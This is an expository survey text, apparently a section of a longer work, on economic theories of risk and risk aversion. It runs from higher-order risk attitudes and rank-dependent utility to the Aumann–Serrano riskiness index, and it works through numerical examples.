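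The same construction can be repeated. A temperate person, faced with two independent fair gambles, prefers an even chance of getting one or the other to an even chance of getting both or neither. If each gamble is a coin toss to win or lose 2, the temperate person prefers a single such toss to a 1/8 chance of winning 4, a 1/8 chance of losing 4, and otherwise no change. Temperance corresponds to a fourth derivative of the utility function that is never positive. Eeckhoudt and Schlesinger define attitudes of every higher order in the same way, by asking which of two gambles a person would rather add another fair gamble to. They prove that the attitude of order n fixes the sign of the nth derivative, positive for odd n and negative for even n.

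Eeckhoudt and Schlesinger hoped that such simple choices would suit experiments, but they saw a difficulty with temperance. Psychologists might expect many people to be drawn to the alternative that offers a good chance of no change, three in four in the example. If those people count as risk averters, risk averters don't all hate the same thing.

The economist Steinar Ekern had already classified risks along these lines in 1980. As Eeckhoudt and Schlesinger recount, Ekern used stochastic dominance to define when one gamble has more nth-degree risk than another, and showed that it does when everyone whose utility function has an nth derivative of the right sign prefers the other gamble. Mean-preserving spreads are increases in second-degree risk. The low-tail gamble has more third-degree risk than the high-tail gamble, and winning or losing 4 one time in four has more fourth-degree risk than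 always winning or losing 2.

Ekern's groups are much larger than the ones above because he restricts only one derivative of the utility function. His third-degree group includes people with the utility functions x² and −x², whose third derivatives are zero. These people can agree only about gambles with the same variance, so a mean-preserving spread, which raises the variance, is never an increase in third-degree risk. Each of Ekern's groups defines a different kind of risk, and none of these kinds contains the others.

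Conditions on these higher orders cannot settle the comparison of A and B, however many we impose. People with constant absolute risk aversion have utility functions whose derivatives alternate in sign at every order, so they have every attitude that Eeckhoudt and Schlesinger define. But they prefer A if their absolute risk aversion is 0.1 and B if it is 0.2.

### How much of the charge survives

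Whether A or B is riskier depends on whom we admit:

| Who counts as a risk averter | Which gamble they agree is riskier |
|---|---|
| People with concave quadratic utility | B |
| Everyone with concave utility | no agreement |
| People with concave utility and a third derivative that is never negative | no agreement |
| People whose absolute risk aversion is at least 0.22 at every level of wealth | A |

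Meyer's ranking relies on the last group for this pair. All four rows are consistent with "risk is what risk-averters hate", although two of them contradict each other.

The definitions of risk and risk aversion aren't viciously circular, because together they give some information. They resemble one equation with two unknowns. They rule out most combinations, such as variance paired with the whole class of risk averters, which was Rothschild and Stiglitz's case against variance. But many combinations remain, and the definitions don't determine which to use. Mathematicians and economists often define two things jointly in this way and then add a condition that fixes one of them. This is harmless if the condition has its own justification.

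The charge of circularity fails against the spread order. The assumption that sure sums are less risky than gambles is enough to determine who counts as risk-averse, provided that we include everyone whose preferences respect it. The noise rule leads to the same order without referring to people, so anyone who accepts that adding noise to a gamble makes it riskier has a reason, independent of what anyone dislikes, to accept that order.

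The charge has more force against rankings that go further than the noise rule. The noise rule does not rank A and B, so a ranking that does so on the ground that risk averters agree must first exclude the risk averters who disagree. There may be good grounds for excluding them. Arrow's expectation about wealth is a plausible ground for admitting only prudent people, because it rests on how people behave and not on a prior view of which gambles are risky. Nobody has offered a comparable reason for admitting only people with quadratic utility, whose absolute risk aversion rises with wealth, contrary to Arrow's expectation.

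Even the successful part of the defence has a limit, because the assumption about sure sums leads to the spread order only because everyone in the group maximises expected utility. People who value gambles in some other way can prefer the sure average of every gamble to the gamble itself and still like some mean-preserving spreads, so "risk averter" can mean more than one thing among them even before risk is defined. *Diversification Preferences in the Theory of Choice* describes a similar case, in which a taste for diversification coincides with risk aversion under expected utility but not in other models.

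## Aversion to risk without curved utility, 1982 to the present

A person who maximises expected utility dislikes fair gambles only if each further euro adds less utility than the one before. Since 1982, economists have also worked with theories in which someone values every euro equally and still turns down a fair coin toss, because they give an even chance of winning a weight of less than one half. Such a person may always prefer a sure sum to a gamble with the same mean and still violate the spread order, by sometimes preferring the more spread out of two gambles with the same mean.

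### Weighting probabilities

Suppose someone values a ticket paying €100 or nothing on a coin toss at €30. Under expected utility, the first €30 must be worth as much to this person as the remaining €70. Alternatively, every euro may be worth the same to them, but they multiply the €100 by 0.3 instead of by its probability, 0.5.

The economist John Quiggin built a theory on this idea in 1982, which economists now call rank-dependent utility. List the outcomes of a gamble from worst to best. Its holder is sure of at least the worst outcome, x₁, and each improvement on it counts according to the chance of getting it:

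V = u(x₁) + h(q₁)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + h(q₂)[u(x₃) − u(x₂)] + …

Here q₁ is the probability of getting more than x₁, q₂ the probability of getting more than x₂, and so on. The weighting function h rises from h(0) = 0 to h(1) = 1. If h(p) = p, the formula gives expected utility. If h(p) is never greater than p, Cohen calls the person weakly pessimistic, since they never give an improvement more weight than its probability.

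In *The Dual Theory of Choice under Risk*, Yaari (1987) kept the weighting function and made utility a straight line, u(x) = x. His theory transforms the probabilities and leaves the amounts of money alone, the reverse of expected utility. He also replaced the independence condition, on mixing the probabilities of gambles, with a condition on mixing their payments.

Suppose we mix the €100 ticket with a sure €50. If a coin decides which of the two the person receives, the result pays €0 or €100 with probability 1/4 each and €50 with probability 1/2. If the person receives half of each, the result pays €25 or €75 with equal probability. Yaari used the second kind of mixture, which averages payments percentile by percentile, the worst with the worst and the best with the best, so neither gamble can offset the other's losses (Experimental Economics Center 2006). Yaari required that if a person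 prefers X to Y, they still prefer X to Y after each is averaged in this way with the same third gamble.

### Allais's tickets

This theory can account for the way people often respond to a pair of choices that Allais devised in 1953. In each, one ticket is drawn from 100. The first choice is between $1 million for certain and a gamble in which one ticket pays nothing, ten pay $5 million and 89 pay $1 million. The second is between a gamble in which eleven tickets pay $1 million and one in which ten pay $5 million, with all other tickets paying nothing. Stefánsson and Bradley report that many people take the certain million in the first case and the chance of $5 million in the second.

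No utility function fits both choices, because within each choice 89 of the tickets pay the same whichever option the person takes, and the remaining eleven tickets offer the same alternatives both times. Someone with straight-line utility and the weighting function h(p) = p³ chooses this way. They value the gamble in the first choice at about $974,000, less than the certain million. In the second choice, they value the ten tickets at $5,000 and the eleven tickets at $1,331.

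*Risk attitudes in axiomatic decision theory* (Baccelli 2018) discusses Machina's conditional certainty equivalent, the sure sum that is as good as one part of a gamble when the rest of the gamble stays in place. For the person with h(p) = p³, ten chances in eleven of winning $5 million are worth about $913,000 when the other 89 of the 100 tickets pay $1 million, and about $3.76 million when they pay nothing. The person is more risk-averse when a large prize is nearly certain. Expected utility excludes such changes because, given some standard assumptions, the independence condition holds exactly when the conditional certainty equivalent never depends on the rest of the gamble.

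### A person who likes a spread

Now take a person with straight-line utility and a less regular weighting function:

| Probability p | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight h(p) | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 1 |

Between these points, h follows straight lines. We can apply it to the two tickets that illustrated the spread order, each with four equally likely prizes. The ticket with prizes of 0, 10, 10 and 20 gives at least 10 with probability 0.75 and 20 with probability 0.25, so its value is

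10 × 0.5 + 10 × 0.05 = 5.5.

The ticket with prizes of 0, 5, 15 and 20 is a mean-preserving spread of it. Its value is

5 × 0.5 + 10 × 0.45 + 5 × 0.05 = 7.25.

Both tickets pay 10 on average. This person would rather have 10 for certain than either ticket, but prefers the riskier ticket to the less risky one.

They are weakly risk-averse because h(p) never exceeds p. Each improvement then adds no more to a gamble's value than to its average, so no gamble is worth more than its average. The condition is also necessary when utility is linear, because a gamble that pays 1 with probability p and otherwise nothing has value h(p) and average p.

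Strong risk aversion requires more. Moving the two middle prizes from 10 and 10 to 5 and 15 takes 5 × h(0.75) + 5 × h(0.25) from the gamble's value and adds 10 × h(0.5). The person dislikes the change only if h(0.5) is at most the average of h(0.25) and h(0.75). That average is 0.275 and h(0.5) is 0.45, so this person likes the change. To dislike every such change, a person needs a convex weighting function, one that never becomes less steep. For rank-dependent utility in general, Chew Soo Hong, Edi Karni and Zvi Safra proved in 1987 that strong risk aversion requires a convex h and a concave u.

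The person in the example gives half of the total weight to the worst of four equally likely prizes, 0.4 to the second best and 0.05 to each of the others. Few people are likely to weight prizes this way, but a consistent example is enough to show that weak risk aversion does not imply strong risk aversion.

A defender of expected utility can object that this person changes their mind after the draw. Before the draw, they would pay up to 1.75 to have any prize of 10 replaced by a coin toss between 5 and 15. If they pay and then draw a 10, they value the coin toss on its own at 5 + 10 × 0.45 = 9.5, so they would now pay up to 0.5 to have the 10 back. People who follow Samuelson's advice to ignore what can no longer happen avoid paying twice. A defender of rank-dependent utility can answer that a person may stick to a plan, because the danger of drawing 0 was real when they made it. The objection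 therefore concerns what a rational person does over time, and doesn't show that their preferences at the moment of choice are inconsistent.

### What the weighting function explains

Cohen gives conditions under which concave utility and weak risk aversion can each occur without the other in rank-dependent utility. Someone with utility x² for gains values each further euro more than the one before, but is weakly risk-averse if h(p) is never above p². If h(p) = p³, this person would exchange the €100 ticket for about €35. Conversely, someone with concave utility, who values each further euro less than the one before, can prefer every gamble to its average if they are optimistic enough about the chance of winning.

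Small gambles also matter more. With straight-line utility, a coin toss to win or lose s has the value −s + 2s × h(0.5), which is −0.1s for the person in the table. Doubling the stake doubles the cost, whereas under Pratt's formula, which depends on variance, the cost quadruples. The probability premium, the extra chance of winning that makes an even-stakes bet acceptable, doesn't shrink with the stake. The person in the table needs a 75% chance of winning, whether the stake is one euro or a thousand. Eeckhoudt and Laeven (2015), in *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large under Rank-Dependent Utility*, nevertheless show that a local index like Arrow and Pratt's can be linked to both the risk premium and the probability premium in the newer theories.

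Gamble A and Gamble B are still as hard to rank as before. The person in the table values A at −3 + 8 × 0.45 = 0.6. Since h(1/8) is 0.025, they value B at −1 + 16 × 0.025 = −0.6, so they accept A and refuse B. Other people with straight-line utility have h(p) = p^a, which is convex when a is greater than 1. These people are all strongly risk-averse, but they prefer A if a is below about 1.7 and B if a is higher, which makes them more pessimistic.

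The capital rule based on scenarios is a case of Yaari's theory. Suppose a regulator considers every scenario in which no outcome becomes more than k times as likely as stated. The risk the regulator calculates is minus the value of the gamble to a person with straight-line utility and h(p) = 1 − k(1 − p), or zero where that is negative. With k = 1.2, this person values A at 0.2 and B at −1, which are the regulator's figures with the sign reversed. A regulator who chooses k is therefore choosing a degree of pessimism.

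People often give small chances too much weight, which favours B. According to Tversky and Wakker's *Risk Attitudes and Decision Weights* (1995), an event has more impact when it turns an impossibility into a possibility, or a possibility into a certainty, than when it only makes a possibility more or less likely. Stefánsson and Bradley quote experiments that Tversky and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman published in 1992, in which subjects put a median value of $14 on a 5% chance of $100 and $78 on a 95% chance. One weighting function of this shape is √p/(√p + √(1 − p))². With straight-line utility, it gives A a value of −0.17 and B a value of 2.4, more than twice B's average. Someone with these preferences is averse to A and drawn to B, and so is neither risk-averse nor risk-seeking in general.

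### Four kinds of spread

In her 1995 survey, Cohen placed aversion to Quiggin's monotone spreads between weak and strong risk aversion. A spread is monotone if it leaves the average unchanged and does not narrow the gap between any two percentiles. Changing prizes of 5, 10, 10, 15 to 0, 10, 10, 20 is monotone, but changing 0, 10, 10, 20 to 0, 5, 15, 20 is not, because the gap between the two highest prizes falls from 10 to 5. The second change adds 5 to the third prize and nothing to the fourth, so it works partly as a hedge.

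Cohen illustrates the difference with Alain Chateauneuf's example about incomes. Four people earn 800, 900, 1,000 and 1,100. If 50 moves from the third person to the second, the incomes become 800, 950, 950 and 1,100, which is more equal under the spread order. The poorest person may disagree, because they received nothing while someone better off gained. If the incomes instead become 850, 925, 975 and 1,050, every gap between them narrows.

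Cohen also uses an example to suggest that too many changes count as increases in risk under the spread order. One gamble mostly wins or loses 1,000, with one chance in a thousand each of winning and of losing 2 million. The other usually pays nothing but has two chances in a thousand of each extreme. The second is a mean-preserving spread of the first, although its result is closer to the average more than 99% of the time. Cohen thinks that many weakly risk-averse people would choose the second. That is a guess, and people who notice that the second gamble doubles the chance of losing 2 million might well choose the first.

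*Four notions of mean preserving increase in risk* (Chateauneuf, Cohen and Meilijson, 2004) compares four orders, each built from a different kind of spread. The simplest spread of each kind moves just two outcomes apart. For each kind, the table gives such a spread with four equally likely prizes, the value that the person with the irregular weighting function attaches to the gamble before and after the spread, and the condition under which someone with straight-line utility dislikes every spread of that kind.

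| Outcomes that move apart | Example | Value before and after | Condition for disliking all such spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst and best | 5, 10, 10, 15 to 0, 10, 10, 20 | 7.75, then 5.5 | h(p) is never above p |
| Worst and middle | 10, 10, 12, 20 to 8, 8, 16, 20 | 11.3, then 11.8 | also, (1 − h(p))/(1 − p) never falls as p rises |
| Middle and best | 0, 10, 20, 20 to 0, 6, 22, 22 | 9.5, then 10.2 | also, h(p)/p never falls as p rises |
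| Two in the middle | 0, 10, 10, 20 to 0, 5, 15, 20 | 5.5, then 7.25 | h is convex |

Spreads between the worst and best outcomes generate the monotone order, and spreads in the middle generate the full spread order. The person in the example dislikes only the monotone kind. A concave utility function never makes someone like any of these kinds of spread if they would otherwise dislike it.

Each condition also defines an order of risk through the shared preferences of the people who satisfy it. If everyone with straight-line utility and a convex weighting function prefers X to Y, and the averages are equal, then Y is riskier in Rothschild and Stiglitz's sense. This supports the spread order, because people with no curvature in their utility agree on the same ranking as people who maximise expected utility. But the larger group of all weakly risk-averse people with straight-line utility agrees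 only about monotone spreads.

"Risk is what risk-averters hate" therefore picks out a different thing for each group. In expected utility, the assumption that getting a gamble's average for sure is better than the gamble was enough to determine what everyone in the group hated. In rank-dependent utility, two people can both accept this assumption, yet one may be happy with a spread that the other would pay to avoid. If we allow weakly risk-averse preferences of any form, people who hold them need not agree on anything beyond the assumption itself.

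Baccelli uses these differences to classify theories. In expected utility, anyone who is weakly risk-averse is averse to all mean-preserving spreads, including monotone ones. In Yaari's theory, weak risk aversion implies aversion to monotone spreads but not to all mean-preserving spreads. In rank-dependent utility, it implies neither. In a theory where a person judges each gamble by the least favourable of several utility functions, someone who always prefers gambles to their averages must like every mean-preserving spread, but someone who always prefers the averages need not dislike every such spread. Baccelli knows of no theory other than expected utility in which both preferences determine a person's attitude to every mean-preserving spread, although he shows that this property alone does not single out expected utility.

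A defender of expected utility could count the rigidity as an advantage, since it means that all risk-averse people dislike the same thing. That would be a reason to want the theory to be true, but it would not be evidence that people's preferences fit it.

### Choosing an order by its use

The narrower orders also solve problems within expected utility. Ross had found that a more risk-averse person may pay less than another to remove part of a risk. For monotone reductions in risk, and only for those, Arrow and Pratt's ranking of people by risk aversion always predicts who pays more. A similar restriction resolves the puzzle of investors who buy more of an asset when it becomes riskier. If the increase in risk is a monotone spread, an investor whose absolute risk aversion falls with wealth buys less. Chateauneuf and colleagues add that aversion to risk increases, as defined by the order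 built from spreads of the worst and middle outcomes, is the weakest attitude under which a policy with a deductible is always the best insurance for its price.

These results show which order suits each purpose, but leave open which one ranks gambles by risk. *Risk Aversion and Insurance Propensity* argues for the full spread order by linking strong risk aversion to partial insurance. Its test offers someone with uncertain wealth several payments with the same distribution, one of which is an insurance contract and so pays more when wealth is lower. The link holds whether the contract covers a fixed share of the loss or has a deductible and an upper limit. The paper suggests that the popularity of such contracts may be evidence that most policyholders are strongly risk-averse.

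The evidence is weak, because policyholders normally choose between a contract and no contract. The person with the irregular weighting function, who is not strongly risk-averse, would also buy partial insurance. If they hold the ticket paying 0, 5, 15 or 20 and insure half of it on fair terms, it pays 5, 7.5, 12.5 or 15, and its value to them rises from 7.25 to about 8.6. Telling them apart from a strongly risk-averse person would require offering them a payment that has the same odds as the insurance but is not matched to their losses. The form of the contract also matters, since according to *Risk-insurance parity*, favouring contracts that have only a deductible, or only a limit, corresponds to neither weak nor strong risk aversion, although both contracts are common.

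### Two attitudes in one curve

Yaari had a philosophical reason for separating money from probabilities. He wrote that risk aversion and the diminishing worth of money are "horses of different colors", although expected utility theory treats them as the same thing. Stefánsson and Bradley retell two stories that show the difference.

The philosopher Bengt Hansson described a professional gambler who refuses to exchange his only copy of a favourite book for an even chance of getting three copies or none. A decision analyst concludes that he is risk-averse. The gambler replies that he is neutral towards risk but has almost no use for a second or third copy. John Watkins described the opposite case, a person who values each further sum of money as much as the last but turns down favourable bets out of a dislike of gambling. In expected utility theory, both people have concave utility functions.

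Defenders of expected utility have replied that people cannot know how much they value outcomes without considering which gambles they would take. Stefánsson and Bradley answer that the gambler can know a spare copy is of little use to him without measuring its value exactly. Another reply is that the utility function merely represents choices, so the reasons behind them do not matter. Stefánsson and Bradley object that we often want to explain a choice as well as describe it, that advisers who recommend a choice need utilities that exist before it, and that a theory of practical reasoning should distinguish different reasons. These objections have force against anyone who uses concave utility to explain why people refuse gambles, but much less against Friedman and Savage, who only wanted to predict choices.

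### Buchak's risk function

The philosopher Lara Buchak proposed in 2013 that a rational person has three separate attitudes. A probability function represents beliefs, a utility function represents desires, and a risk function represents how the person trades off the chance of good outcomes against the danger of bad ones. Her formula is the rank-dependent one with the risk function in place of h and the person's own degrees of belief in place of known probabilities. Quiggin's successors mostly want to describe behaviour, whereas Buchak's theory concerns what rationality permits.

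Stefánsson and Bradley give the example of Ann and Bob, who value money in the same way. Ann will pay up to $5 for an even chance of $10, and Bob will pay at most $3. If a dollar is always worth the same to both, Ann's risk function gives the probability 0.5 a weight of 0.5, and Bob's gives it a weight of 0.3. On the usual reading of expected utility, the difference would have to come from their beliefs or from how they value money.

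Buchak holds that the risk function represents neither a belief nor a desire. It measures how a person "structures the potential realizations of some of his aims". Stefánsson and Bradley find this hard to accept, because she describes desires as attitudes that we try to make the world fit. Bob would rather hold $5 than the bet, and he will hedge and refuse bets to make the world fit that preference, so by her description his attitude to risk looks like a desire.

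The objection does not affect Buchak's formula, since calling Ann's and Bob's attitudes desires does not change what they choose. But it changes what risk aversion is an aversion to. If risk aversion is a desire, it needs an object, and Stefánsson and Bradley propose that the object is the way chances are distributed.

### Desires about chances

Stefánsson and Bradley extend the decision theory of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in which people attach desirability to propositions, to include propositions about chances, such as "the chance of getting $100 is one half". A person can then value each extra dollar equally and still find a half chance of $100 less desirable than $50, because raising the chance from one half to one adds more desirability than raising it from zero to one half. Expected utility is the special case in which the desirability of a lottery is the average of its prizes'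 desirabilities, weighted by their chances. Attitudes to chances may also differ between goods, so a gambler can be risk neutral about money and extremely cautious about health.

A defender of expected utility can ask why anyone should care about a chance for its own sake. Once you know whether you won the $100, it seems pointless to care how likely it was. Stefánsson and Bradley reply that this indifference, which they call chance neutrality, is a substantive claim about what is worth wanting. Decision theorists usually take rationality to require only that a person's desires be consistent with one another.

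Their account has a consequence for curved utility when people do not know the chances. Suppose one coin is known to be fair, and another has either two heads or two tails, but nobody can tell which. Many people would pay more to bet on heads with the fair coin. If the prize is $10, a bet on the fair coin gives a half chance of winning it. A bet on the other coin gives either no chance or certainty, which the person considers equally likely. If $10 has a desirability of 1 and nothing has a desirability of 0, the bet on the other coin is worth one half, so anyone who prefers the fair coin values a half chance of $10 at more than one half.

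If the same person would also rather have $5 than the bet on the fair coin, then $5 must be worth more than one half too, and the first $5 more than the second. So anyone with both of these common preferences must value additional money less. Stefánsson and Bradley separate the two attitudes, but they still need the curve for money. Choices between sure sums and chances of a fixed prize also can't show how much each attitude contributes. For example, Tversky and Kahneman's median of $36 for a half chance of $100 fits either a straight line for money with a half chance worth 0.36, or a curve for money with $36 and the half chance both worth 0.6.

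### Separating the attitudes within expected utility

In *What's in a u?*, Alaoui and Penta (2025) reply that the two attitudes are distinct, but that separating them does not require giving up expected utility. They measure what money is worth to a person under certainty with an imaginary second good, a yardstick. If f(m) is the amount of the yardstick that the person finds exactly as good as the sum m, then the person ranks sure combinations of money and yardstick by f(m) + y, where y is the amount of the yardstick they have.

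Gambles bring in a further function, g, so that utility becomes g(f(m) + y). Alaoui and Penta require that the amount of the yardstick a person holds make no difference to which money gambles they prefer. Adding y must therefore leave all choices unchanged, and only two kinds of g have this property, a straight line or a function with constant absolute risk aversion. With y set to zero, the utility of money is u(m) = g(f(m)), and absolute risk aversion splits into two parts:

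−u″(m)/u′(m) = αf′(m) − f″(m)/f′(m).

Alaoui and Penta interpret α, the constant absolute risk aversion of g, as the person's attitude to pure risk. The last term depends only on how quickly the worth of an extra dollar declines. Ann and Bob can therefore both have f(m) = m, with α = 0 for Ann and about 0.18 per dollar for Bob.

Bernoulli's dice player, who owns 100 ducats and stakes 50 on a fair toss, shows how the two parts combine. If the worth of money to the player is its logarithm, as Bernoulli thought, and α is 1, then utility is −1/m, apart from its scale. The player is then indifferent between taking the bet and having 75 ducats for certain, so taking the bet is as bad as losing 25 ducats. For a player whose only reason for caution is the declining worth of money, it is as bad as losing about 13.

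Alaoui and Penta apply the idea to firms. Economists have usually assumed that a profit-maximising firm must be neutral towards risk, although firms buy insurance. Yaari offered his theory partly to avoid this assumption. For Alaoui and Penta, the firm measures value in money itself, so f(m) = m, but α can still be positive. Such a firm would produce less when its product's price became more uncertain. They also note that Dietrich reached a similar constant for intrinsic risk attitude in 2025, using a different approach and different assumptions.

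The separation depends on the yardstick. Someone with the utility function −1/m might value money by its logarithm and have an α of 1, or might value money by −1/m and be neutral towards pure risk. In either case they would accept and refuse the same money gambles. Alaoui and Penta propose to tell the two cases apart by finding a real good that behaves approximately like the yardstick. A sceptic in Bernoulli's tradition can object that f only records how much of the yardstick a person would exchange for money. If each further unit of the yardstick brings less satisfaction, the curve of g could reflect that decline and not a dislike of risk.

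Alaoui and Penta's proposal also retains the independence condition, so it can't account for people's choices among Allais's tickets or for a person who is weakly but not strongly risk-averse. Under the proposal, a person with a concave u dislikes every mean-preserving spread, whatever explains the concavity. Hansson's gambler and Watkins's opponent of gambling would refuse a bet for different reasons, but if they had the same utility function, they would take the same gambles.

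## The Aumann–Serrano index of riskiness, 2008

Alaoui and Penta divide a person's risk aversion into two parts, but neither part measures how risky a gamble is. Aumann and Serrano similarly objected that Arrow and Pratt measured aversion to risk but not risk itself. They compared this to being able to say that a film was too long but not that it lasted three hours.

Aumann and Serrano's measure first appeared in a 2004 working paper on why people reject small gambles. They admit that it still had "somewhat of an ad hoc flavor" then. Their 2008 article gives it a foundation by proving that it is the only index, apart from the choice of unit, that satisfies two conditions.

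### The two conditions

The main condition relies on a very strict comparison between people. Aumann and Serrano call Ida uniformly more risk-averse than Tom if, whenever she accepts a gamble at some level of wealth, he accepts it at every level, and the reverse is not true. Pratt compared people at the same wealth, whereas here Ida's lowest absolute risk aversion at any wealth must be at least as great as Tom's highest.

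*Duality* requires that if Ida is uniformly more risk-averse than Tom and accepts a gamble at some wealth, then Tom accepts any less risky gamble at that wealth.

*Positive homogeneity* requires that multiplying every amount in a gamble by a positive number multiplies its riskiness by the same number. A gamble that loses 6 or gains 10 is therefore twice as risky as Gamble A, which loses 3 or gains 5.

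Duality is an exact version of the idea that "risk is what risk-averters hate". It constrains an index only when one person is far more cautious than another, which Aumann and Serrano think makes it hard to reject. Because the condition is so weak, it is surprising that only one ranking satisfies it.

### Why only one index satisfies them

A gamble here must have a positive average and some chance of a loss. For every such gamble g, exactly one positive number R(g) solves

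E[exp(−g/R(g))] = 1.

To see why, write α for 1/R and consider the average of exp(−αg) as α increases from zero. It starts at 1 and falls at first, because its initial slope is minus the gamble's average. Its graph bends upwards, and the possible loss eventually makes it grow without limit, so it returns to 1 exactly once. This happens at α = 0.131 for Gamble A, and at α = 0.109 for Gamble B, which loses 1 with probability 7/8 or gains 15. Riskiness is the reciprocal of α, about 7.7 for A and 9.2 for B.

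A person with constant absolute risk aversion α has utility −exp(−αw), and so accepts the gamble g exactly when the average of exp(−αg) is below 1, which is true when α is less than 1/R(g). R(g) is therefore the reciprocal of the absolute risk aversion at which such a person is indifferent between taking and refusing the gamble.

The index satisfies duality. Suppose Ida accepts g, and h is less risky than g. Let a be Ida's lowest absolute risk aversion and b Tom's highest, so that b ≤ a. Someone with constant absolute risk aversion a is at most as cautious as Ida and so also accepts g, which means a < 1/R(g). Since h is less risky, 1/R(g) < 1/R(h), so b < 1/R(h) and someone with constant absolute risk aversion b accepts h. Tom is at most as cautious as that person, so he accepts h too.

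No other ranking satisfies both duality and homogeneity, as A and B illustrate. Suppose some other index ranked A riskier than B. Suppose also that Ida has a constant absolute risk aversion of 0.125 and Tom has one of 0.115. Ida accepts A, because 0.125 is below A's threshold of 0.131. Tom refuses B, because 0.115 is above B's threshold of 0.109. Duality forbids this, because the more risk-averse person accepts the gamble ranked riskier while the less risk-averse person refuses the one ranked safer. If the other index ranked A and B equally risky, then by homogeneity shrinking B by a tiny fraction would make A the riskier, and the same contradiction would follow. The argument applies to any two gambles with different values of R, because two people can always have different risk aversions that lie between the gambles' thresholds.

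For any gamble g, some multiple of A, say t times A, is exactly as risky as g on the other index. The two indices rank gambles the same way, so t times A is also as risky as g on R. Because both indices are homogeneous, the value of g on each index is t times the value of A, so one index is a constant multiple of the other.

Neither condition is enough alone. The average of a gamble is homogeneous but violates duality, and R rounded down to a whole number satisfies duality but is not homogeneous. Duality matters more, however, because Aumann and Serrano show that it determines the whole ranking of gambles without homogeneity, provided the index also changes continuously and falls when a gamble improves for sure.

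### What the numbers mean

| Gamble | Riskiness |
|---|---|
| Gamble A | 7.7 |
| Gamble B | 9.2 |
| Lose 100 or gain 105, with equal probability | 2,100 |
| Decline insurance on a rental car | 7,491 |

Riskiness is measured in money, and Aumann and Serrano suggest a benchmark for it. A gamble that loses a given sum with probability 1/e, or about 37%, and otherwise wins a very large amount has a riskiness very close to that sum. Gamble A is therefore about as risky as a gamble with a 37% chance of losing 7.7 and a very large prize otherwise.

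Losses affect the index more than gains do. A coin toss that loses 1 or gains an enormous amount has a riskiness of 1.44. Cutting the prize to 3 raises the riskiness only to 1.64. Cutting it to 1.1, so that the toss is barely favourable, raises the riskiness to 11.

The economist Matthew Rabin wrote in 2000 that most people would refuse a bet on losing $100 or gaining $105. His claim is hard to check outside a laboratory, because nobody sells such bets. Aumann and Serrano propose looking instead at real decisions of similar riskiness, such as whether to buy insurance. If a car rental firm charges $100 to cover a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $20,000, a driver who declines the insurance gains $100 with probability 0.999 and loses $19,900 otherwise, compared with buying it. That gamble has a riskiness of $7,491, more than three times that of Rabin's bet. So a driver with constant absolute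 risk aversion who declines the insurance would also accept Rabin's bet.

For people with Bernoulli's logarithmic utility, the index works as a rough threshold for wealth. They accept a gamble if even its worst outcome would leave them with more than R, and refuse it if even its best outcome would leave them with less than R. They therefore accept Rabin's bet if they own more than 2,200 and refuse it if they own less than 1,995. The rule is less informative about A because A's amounts are large compared with its riskiness. It implies only that they accept A if they own more than 10.7.

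### Dominance, sums and dilution

The index agrees with the spread order and with both kinds of stochastic dominance wherever they rank two gambles. If g dominates h, the average of exp(−αg) is lower than that of exp(−αh) for every positive α, so it returns to 1 at a larger α and R(g) is smaller. The index also ranks all the pairs that those orders leave unranked. One example is A and the gamble that pays very slightly more than 1 except for a one-in-a-million chance of losing 3.01. The spread order cannot compare the two, and Meyer's definition makes the second gamble riskier. The index sensibly gives it a riskiness of 0.22, against 7.7 for A.

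Riskiness does not add up across independent gambles. If g and h are independent and both have riskiness r, then the average of exp(−(g + h)/r) is the product of the averages of exp(−g/r) and exp(−h/r). Both equal 1, so g + h also has riskiness r. Two independent plays of A have a riskiness of 7.7, the same as one play, but doubling the stakes on one play gives 15.3. A pension fund whose investments are independent can therefore keep its total riskiness under a limit by keeping each investment under it.

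Real investments are seldom independent, and Li extends the result to some dependent gambles. If two gambles tend to do well or badly together, in a sense that Li makes precise, their sum is at least as risky as the less risky of them. If one tends to do well when the other does badly, the sum is at most as risky as the riskier of them. In every case, the riskiness of the sum is at most the two riskinesses added together.

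More strangely, diluting a gamble leaves its riskiness unchanged. If a coin toss decides whether you must take A or can walk away with nothing gained or lost, the diluted gamble has the same riskiness as A. So does a one-in-a-million chance of having to take A. Aumann and Serrano answer that anyone who maximises expected utility accepts the diluted gamble exactly when they accept the original. But this need not hold for people who don't maximise expected utility. For example, a person with linear utility and the weighting function h(p) = p^1.4 dislikes every mean-preserving spread. They value A at 0.03 and accept it, but they value the coin-toss version at −0.28 and refuse it.

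For a normally distributed gamble g with average μ and variance σ², the average of exp(−αg) is exp(−αμ + α²σ²/2). This equals 1 when α = 2μ/σ², so the riskiness, 1/α, is σ²/(2μ). For A, which is not normal, the formula gives 8, close to the true 7.7. For B it gives 14, far above the true 9.2, because B's long upper tail raises the variance as much as an equally long tail of losses would.

Adding a sure 1 to both of A's outcomes lowers its riskiness from 7.7 to 3.3, whereas a coherent measure would fall by only 1. The index is therefore not the amount of capital that would make a gamble acceptable.

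### How objective the index is

People with constant absolute risk aversion disagree about A and B, preferring A up to a risk aversion of about 0.17 and B beyond it. Duality selects the index by which gambles people accept, so it may seem odd that the index can rank the two.

Aumann and Serrano avoid the disagreement by considering which gambles a person would accept, rather than which of two gambles the person would choose. Among people with constant absolute risk aversion, anyone who accepts B also accepts A, and those with a risk aversion between 0.109 and 0.131 accept only A. Those who prefer B to A are so risk-averse that they refuse both.

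Other risk averters do not fit the pattern. Aumann and Serrano give the example of a person with the utility function min(2x, x) for changes in wealth x, who weighs each unit lost twice as heavily as each unit gained. This person values A at ½ × 5 − ½ × 6 = −0.5 and refuses it. They value B at ⅛ × 15 − ⅞ × 2 = 0.125 and accept it. Slightly smoothing the function's kink at zero doesn't change these choices. A regulator who allowed gambles with a riskiness of up to 8 would therefore permit A, which this person refuses, and forbid B, which they accept.

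Aumann and Serrano reply that a gamble's desirability depends not only on its riskiness but also on its average, its largest possible loss and the rest of its distribution. That is a fair answer to someone who expects the safer of two gambles always to be better. It is less convincing here, because the person with the kinked utility is deciding whether to accept each gamble, and the index gets its meaning from which gambles people accept.

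Li constructs a person who accepts one gamble at every level of wealth but, at one level, refuses a less risky gamble. The accepted gamble wins 1 with probability 0.7 and otherwise loses 1, and its riskiness is 1.18. The refused gamble wins ½ with probability 0.605 and otherwise loses ½, and its riskiness is 1.17. The person's absolute risk aversion peaks at a wealth of zero and falls on both sides. Starting from zero, the smaller gamble keeps the person's wealth close to the peak, while the larger one moves it further away.

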